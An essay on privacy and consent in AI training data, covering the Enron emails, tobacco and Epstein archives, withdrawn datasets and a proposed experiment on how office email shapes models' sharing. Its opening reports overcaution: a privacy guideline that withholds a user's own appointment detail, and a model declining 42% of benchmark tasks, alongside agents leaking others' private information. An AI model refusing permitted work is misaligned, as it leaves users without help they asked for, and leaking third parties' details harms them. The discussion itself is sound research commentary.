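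Some privacy tools have the opposite fault and withhold too much. In an example from the instructions for Wang and colleagues' extra step, a user asks an assistant to write to a colleague, Maria, about a quarterly report and the user's own medical appointment. The sample answer forbids any detail of the appointment, even though it is the user's to disclose and the user asked the assistant to mention it. An optional guideline in the same paper tells the model to leave out precise dates, times and locations and to remove anything doubtful, so an agent that followed it strictly couldn't tell Carol when the call was.

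Developers' own rules for their models can be more flexible. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said that models should not provide private or sensitive information about people on request, even if it was available somewhere online. They also said that what counts as private depends partly on context, which is closer to contextual integrity than Wang and colleagues' guideline is. But the rule covers requests for private information, and in most of the agent tests nobody had asked for any.

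Goel and Gurevych use a better scoring method, which records both what a message must include and what it must leave out, so an agent can't score well by staying silent. GPT-5.4, for instance, leaked in only 19% of their scenarios, but it declined 42% of them. It leaked in 32% of the scenarios it attempted.

### Borrowing the courts' rules

A developer can remove private information before training instead of correcting a model's behaviour afterwards. In *Pile of Law* (2022), Henderson, Krass and colleagues looked for a principled way to choose what to remove. They collected about 256 GB of court opinions, contracts, regulations and other legal documents from 35 sources. Courts and agencies had already decided what to keep out of most of these documents. In an article by Stanford Law School, Krass suggested importing those standards into machine learning.

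Some of the standards are simple. Henderson and colleagues compared US federal courts and agencies with courts in Germany, China and Canada, and found that none normally publishes dates of birth, bank account numbers or identity numbers. Nearly all protect children's names. Many of these rules, including the US federal courts' rule on birth dates, apply even to information that is already public.

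Other rules depend on the country or the kind of case. German courts remove all identifying details from published judgments, while US courts name the parties in ordinary civil cases but usually let people who allege sexual assault use a pseudonym. US agencies keep immigration and disability-benefit applications out of public view, and publish decisions about veterans' benefits without names. Henderson and colleagues propose using the US court rules as a minimum for training data and having software learn from the documents how to make the harder decisions. They also suggest letting people ask for their information to be removed.

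The minimum would have required removing the social security numbers and dates of birth from the Enron and tobacco files used in AI. Henderson and colleagues note that EleutherAI left some sources out of the Pile because of racist or explicit content but didn't check how much sensitive personal information was in the rest.

It would do less for Joan, because the courts' minimum doesn't cover diagnoses. A filter trained on the veterans' cases might replace her name, making it harder for a model to connect her with her illness. But Martin would still be telling a customer about a colleague's MS, so removing names would leave the example of how to share information unchanged.

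Removing every such message might not help either. Gao and colleagues think models must be able to read bad material without adopting it. That makes some sense for confidences, because a model that had never read an email like Martin's might not understand what "please keep it to yourself" requires. But it doesn't justify keeping Joan's name. A model can learn not to copy Martin's indiscretion and still memorise her diagnosis, and an invented email would teach the same lesson without exposing anyone.

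### An experiment that could settle it

No published study appears to have isolated how the Enron emails, or any similar archive, affect the way models share information. *Privacy Collapse* measures sharing decisions but doesn't use an archive. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) fine-tunes models on data from the Enron emails but measures memorisation. The agent benchmarks compare finished products that differ in far more than their training data, so the gap between Claude and Gemini can't show what either learned from office email.

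A convincing test would start with an open model whose published training data excludes the Enron emails. Researchers would then train several copies of it on equal amounts of additional text, varying only the content.

| Additional text | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| General web pages | How much the extra training changes the model by itself |
| Enron emails | The effect of the archive |
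| Invented office emails that keep confidences | Whether any office email has the same effect |
| Enron emails without the messages that reveal other people's private affairs | Whether those disclosures cause the effect |
| Enron emails, each with a line explaining that the writer never agreed to publication | Whether a model behaves differently if the text mentions the lack of consent |

Some of the materials already exist. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) divides the Enron emails into 465,611 for training and 51,740 for testing. It also includes instructions for generating realistic emails from an American energy company around 2000, which researchers could adapt for the invented set.

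Every copy would then get the same further training in following instructions, and the same tasks. The tasks should involve invented people, so that memorised facts about Enron couldn't help, and should require the agent to handle the same information with different recipients. Carol's agent might write to Joan's manager, who knows about her illness, and then to another supplier, who doesn't. The score should count both private information the agent revealed and necessary information it left out. Researchers should also ask each copy whether sharing would be appropriate, because an archive might change how a model acts without changing how it answers that question.

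The test would need many stories to detect a small effect. With the 493 *PrivacyLens* stories and a leak rate of about one third, the margin of error for one model is roughly 4 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 493) ≈ 0.04). Giving every copy the same stories would make the comparison more precise, but several thousand stories would be better. Two models trained on the same text can also differ by chance, so researchers would need to repeat each training run. If the Enron copies still behaved like the others, that would be good evidence the archive does little harm of this kind, at least in models of that size.

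Researchers could run a second version to test fine-tuning, the more likely source of trouble. They would train assistants to answer questions about Enron mailboxes, as OpenPipe did, and compare them with assistants trained on invented mailboxes. In each group, half the assistants would learn to answer every question and half to consider who was asking.

The experiment would use the emails of people who never agreed to it. Researchers could reduce that problem by starting with a fictional archive and varying how often its characters reveal something told to them in confidence. If even frequent disclosures had no effect on the model, researchers would have little reason to repeat the test with real people's emails.

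## What might stand in for consent

In each of the main cases, somebody released, sold or stole an archive without asking every person in it for consent.

| Archive | Who authorised release | Purpose | Who had a say beforehand | Who could have material removed | Did removal reach the copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | A federal regulator | To show the evidence behind its decisions | Companies that had submitted records | Companies, then for ten days anyone in the emails | Not the older ones |
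| Tobacco documents | US states and the companies, in a settlement | To expose the companies' conduct | The states and the companies | The companies, and people who ask the library | Perhaps the search tool INDRA, but not the research datasets |
| Epstein files | Congress | To show how the government had handled his case | Victims' lawyers, who supplied names to redact | Victims and their lawyers | Apparently not the largest dataset |
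| Avocado emails | The firm that wound the company down | Research and technology development | The owner | Nobody in the emails has a right to it | No known removals |
| Failed startups' messages | Founders or owners | To raise money | Founders, owners and sometimes creditors | No known route for staff | Unknown |
| Spirit Airlines data | A bankruptcy court | To raise money for creditors | Unions | Unions, before the transfer | Google should never receive the excluded files |
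| RockYou passwords | Nobody | Theft | Nobody | A regulator, for children's data on the company's own systems | No |

Most of those who had a say before a release were organisations with their own interests. Individuals could usually object only afterwards, and a successful objection changed one copy but not the others. In the Spirit sale, by contrast, the unions bargained before Google received anything. Avocado's licence forbids users to pass the emails on, so a removal could in principle reach every lawful copy, but the people in the emails cannot demand one.

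The Enron, tobacco and Epstein releases were meant for public scrutiny, so training on those files needs a justification of its own.

### Public interest in wrongdoing

Nobody should need a fraudster's permission to publish evidence of fraud. If consent were always necessary, the people with the most to hide could block publication, and the tobacco companies' memos about cancer might still be secret.

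The public-interest argument is hardest to apply to the Epstein files. Much of the evidence against Epstein is what his victims told investigators, so the most important documents are also among the most intimate. The public interest supports publishing what officials did with a victim's statement, but it doesn't require publishing her name.

The public-interest argument also gives little support to training. People can learn what a company did by reading its memo, but pre-training a chatbot on the memo informs nobody. The argument can still apply to INDRA when researchers use it to investigate companies.

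### Data that is already public

Many researchers treat publication as permission. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), a study of how chatbots leak information from documents they look up, uses the Enron emails. Its researchers didn't seek ethics review, on the grounds that the study had no human participants and used only public data. *RedacBench* (2026), which tests whether models can remove sensitive information from text, uses the Enron emails, Hillary Clinton's declassified emails and student essays. Its ethics statement relies on all three being public and widely used.

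This makes some sense. One more study of the Enron emails exposes almost nobody if the researchers are careful, and *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* masks names and phone numbers in the examples it prints. A ban would stop conscientious researchers, but everyone else could still read the emails.

A dataset's wide use is a much worse reason to train on it. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a preprint that defended training on a different stroke dataset, of unconfirmed origin, because it was "widely adopted". The preprint said more than 100 research articles had used the dataset, a figure from a paper that criticised the dataset as unreliable.

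When the Justice Department published Epstein survivors' details by mistake, the publication itself harmed them, so the fact that the details are already public can't excuse repeating that harm. Even deliberate publication may not provide consent from everyone involved. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, criticise what they call the Creative Commons fallacy. A photographer who puts a picture online under an open licence gives up some control over copyright, but can't consent for the people in the picture. Martin's email is similar, except that he never chose to publish it.

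### The authority of employers and governments

Laws bind people who never individually agreed to them. Congress can decide that the public needs to see a set of files, and voters can punish it if they disagree. An employer has weaker authority, but staff know the company runs the mail system, and they can complain or leave.

This kind of authority comes with responsibilities. FERC had to take down the Enron emails when a court ordered it to, and the Justice Department had to explain its mistakes to judges. A developer who downloads the files and cites the agency's decision as permission does not take on the agency's duty to correct errors.

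The employer's claim is weakest after the company has failed, because whoever ends up with the emails had no relationship with the staff. The claim never covered someone like Carol, who worked for a different company.

### What people would have agreed to

Doctors treat unconscious patients without waiting for consent, because nearly everyone would want the treatment. The same reasoning could separate acceptable uses of an archive from unacceptable ones. Many people might let a historian read their routine office email after some decades, but fewer would let a company build a product from it.

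The Spirit agreement provides some evidence of what workers would accept. Their unions dropped their objections once Google agreed to limits on what it would receive. But the sale might have gone ahead without the unions' agreement, so they may have settled for less than they wanted.

Guessing what people would have agreed to is risky even when they have agreed to something similar. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) discusses medical data that US government researchers collected from an Indigenous community at the Gila River reservation, where diabetes is common. Machine learning researchers have since used the data thousands of times as a practice exercise, mostly to improve algorithms unrelated to diabetes. The community's participation in research had not significantly reduced its rates of the disease. Its members' willingness to help with diabetes research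 is poor evidence that they would have agreed to the later uses, although they might have.

The comparison with medicine is also flawed because the unconscious patient benefits from the treatment, while Joan gains nothing when a company trains a model on her diagnosis.

### Archival stewardship

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) suggests that AI developers borrow methods from archivists, who have looked after private papers for much longer. At the Hoover Archives, for example, a mission statement defines what the collection is for, and a more detailed policy sets out what it will accept. Curators then appraise each set of papers, and staff who index the documents may discard some for privacy reasons. Archivists who break their profession's code can face an ethics panel and lose their membership.

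Jo and Gebru also describe Mukurtu, a system in which Indigenous communities store their own material, flag what is sensitive and choose who may see it. A curator of office email could limit access in a similar way, opening routine business messages to anyone, personal ones only to approved researchers and medical details to no one.

OpenAI built WebText, the training set for GPT-2, by following links from Reddit to about eight million documents. Jo and Gebru found no sign that OpenAI had screened the documents for private data.

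They concede that curators are expensive. At a minute per document, one person would need more than 70 years of full-time work to read WebText. But company archives are much smaller. At the same rate, one person could read the Enron emails, roughly 200,000 without duplicates, in about two years. The nine-person team behind Larson and Leach's audit went through 400,000 pages of tobacco documents.

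The power that stewardship gives curators is a more serious worry. Jo and Gebru propose spreading decisions across several people, which would reduce mistakes and favouritism. But if a curator found Martin's email and removed the sentence about Joan, the curator would still be deciding for her. A right of appeal would help Joan only if she knew the archive existed.

The UCSF Industry Documents Library, which holds the tobacco archive, already does some of this. Its *IDL Collection Development Policy* links to written rules on collecting, privacy and takedown requests. According to UC Tech News, the library is testing tools that automate redaction and is preparing ready-to-use research datasets. These datasets could be a great improvement on RVL-CDIP if users had to accept later corrections. Otherwise the library would lose control of a copy once someone downloaded it.

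### Removal on request and withdrawn datasets

Letting people ask for removal takes little effort, and it leaves the decision to the people who care most. It works when later users of the archive honor the requests. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, for example, used only the May 2015 version of the Enron emails, out of respect for employees' removal requests.

Withdrawn image datasets can keep circulating when users don't cooperate, or don't know that they should. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, examined six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut down after criticism. Only the Tiny Images team asked users to delete their copies. It withdrew its collection of 79 million pictures after Prabhu and Birhane found racist slurs among the labels. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of faces, and told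 the Financial Times that "the research challenge is over". Less than two months later, someone uploaded it to Academic Torrents, which also carries the Enron emails.

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan looked for what remained of this dataset and DukeMTMC after their creators withdrew them in 2019.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Photographs of "celebrities", some of them private people | Surveillance video from Duke University's campus |
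| Original dataset | Available from two sites | Not found |
| Derived datasets with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Online repositories with models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Papers from 2020 using it, in a sample of about 20% | 54 | 73 |

If the sample is typical, the full number of papers was about five times higher. An earlier post by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reported that many of the papers using the Duke videos had appeared at the field's most prestigious conferences.

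Withdrawal made the original Duke videos harder to find, but most later papers used derived versions, and their authors may not have known about the withdrawal. Microsoft's terms disappeared along with its website. They had allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the 21 model repositories Peng and colleagues originally found had licences permitting commercial use.

Luccioni and colleagues propose that anyone withdrawing a dataset should publish the reasons and a timetable, and allow appeals. A central register would let researchers look up a dataset's status, and journals and conferences would check it before accepting a paper. The check by journals and conferences is the most promising step because it doesn't depend on finding every copy of the dataset. Journals can already act, and Retraction Watch reports that *Scientific Reports* retracted two papers based on health data of unconfirmed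 origin. But at least two papers published in 2026 used the stroke dataset that Kaggle had removed, and journals have no power over companies that keep their training data secret.

Deleting every copy would also make it harder to study what a model had learned from. Peng and colleagues attribute this concern to Crawford and Paglen, the critics whose exhibitions Lyons objected to. One solution would be to keep a closed copy that only auditors could use.

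### De-identification and invented data

If nobody can connect a document with a person, using it is unlikely to harm that person, and the need for consent is much weaker. Larson and Leach conclude from their test on résumés that there is "no research argument" for preferring the unredacted originals. Their conclusion is convincing for the task of sorting pages.

Ordinary prose is harder to clean because someone can search for a distinctive phrase and find its author. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset about self-harm that includes public forum posts, warns of this risk and says it can't guarantee the writers' anonymity. Its software replaces the identifiers it detects, but it restores entries from other public datasets on the assumption that their creators had already cleaned them. Anything those creators missed would pass into the new dataset. *RedacBench* found that even leading models struggle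 to remove everything sensitive while keeping the text useful.

Invented documents avoid the problem of consent. *RedactionBench* (2026), which also tests the removal of sensitive information, uses 200 documents. Its 16 emails, including a medical referral and a job application, are all invented. *RedactionBench* uses invented documents only where suitable real ones were hard to find, so consent was not the main reason for inventing them. Nobody has shown that using emails from Enron makes *RedacBench* a better test.

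Invented documents are useless to a historian who wants to know what tobacco executives wrote. Another objection is that the models that generate them were trained on real people's writing. Prabhu and Birhane compare models trained on tainted data to blood diamonds. The comparison works best when a developer pays for stolen messages, because the money rewards the theft. Using a model trained on Enron's emails to generate a fictional one doesn't pay anyone for the release, and it exposes real people only if the model repeats a real message.

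### When asking everyone is impossible

Developers can fairly say that they could never get consent from everyone in a large archive. One answer is that they still need it. Doctors who can't find volunteers for a trial don't run it on unwilling patients, and nobody has a right to a dataset of office email. Another answer is that developers who can't ask must instead limit who sees the material, what they do with it and how much harm it can cause.

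US rules for research on people allow the second approach. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver. If the study uses identifiable information, they must also show that they couldn't practicably do it with the identifiers removed. The code of ethics for the AI conference NeurIPS, which Larson and Leach quote, has a similar principle that datasets should "minimize the exposure" of identifying information unless the people concerned have given informed consent.

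The strict answer goes too far, because it would rule out historical work on the tobacco industry and research on violent extremists. But many uses of the Enron emails would fail the test about identifiers, since a model can learn to sort or write email without anyone's real phone number. A chatbot that imitates Epstein has so little value that limiting its harm isn't enough to justify it. When a use has no good purpose, being unable to get consent is a reason not to use the archive.

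The objection also tends to exaggerate the difficulty. The Enron mailboxes belonged to about 150 people, and a university could have traced many of them in 2004. They couldn't have consented for everyone who wrote to them, but they could have pointed out messages about a colleague's illness. Being unable to ask everyone doesn't justify failing to ask the people who can be reached.

### Training and testing

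Using real messages is easier to justify in benchmarks than in training sets. Some privacy tests may not work with invented messages, and the results of those tests could protect many people. One more real email adds almost nothing to pre-training. A model can also be tested on messages without retaining any of their content.

A developer can keep its training data private, while anyone who wants the documents in a benchmark can usually get them. People also train models on benchmarks, and 320,000 of RVL-CDIP's 400,000 pages are for training. Lyons and two colleagues photographed volunteers to study how people perceive facial expressions. After hearing Lyons give a talk, a computer scientist worked with him to train a classifier on the pictures, and many others have since used them to compare algorithms.

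Tests deserve more latitude than training only if they don't circulate the documents, which excludes benchmarks that anyone can download. A library could, for example, keep the emails on its own computers, run other people's models on them and publish only the scores. Outsiders would find it harder to check the results, though the library could admit a few approved reviewers.

Most benchmarks are also small enough to make consent practical. Nobody could contact the writers of eight million web pages, but *RedactionBench* has only 200 documents. Staff at a willing company could donate that many emails after checking with the people mentioned in them.

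### Time and death

Some of the risks fall as an archive ages. Email addresses stop working, and an old job application is less likely to embarrass anyone. A dead person can't suffer from identity theft or embarrassment, though their relatives can. Historians could hardly work if private letters stayed closed forever.

Most of the people in the Enron emails are probably still alive, since someone who wrote one in 2001 at the age of 30 is now about 55. The US government keeps individual census records closed for 72 years, and by that standard an email from 2001 would stay closed until 2073. Multiple sclerosis is lifelong, so if Martin had sent his message in 2001, it would still reveal something true about Joan's health.

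New technology can also make old data more dangerous. Peng and colleagues found that ethical concerns about two influential image datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild and ImageNet, surfaced more than a decade after their release, partly because commercial use had become practical. Enron's employees once had some protection because reading half a million emails was tedious, but an AI agent can now search them all for one person's name and summarise what it finds.
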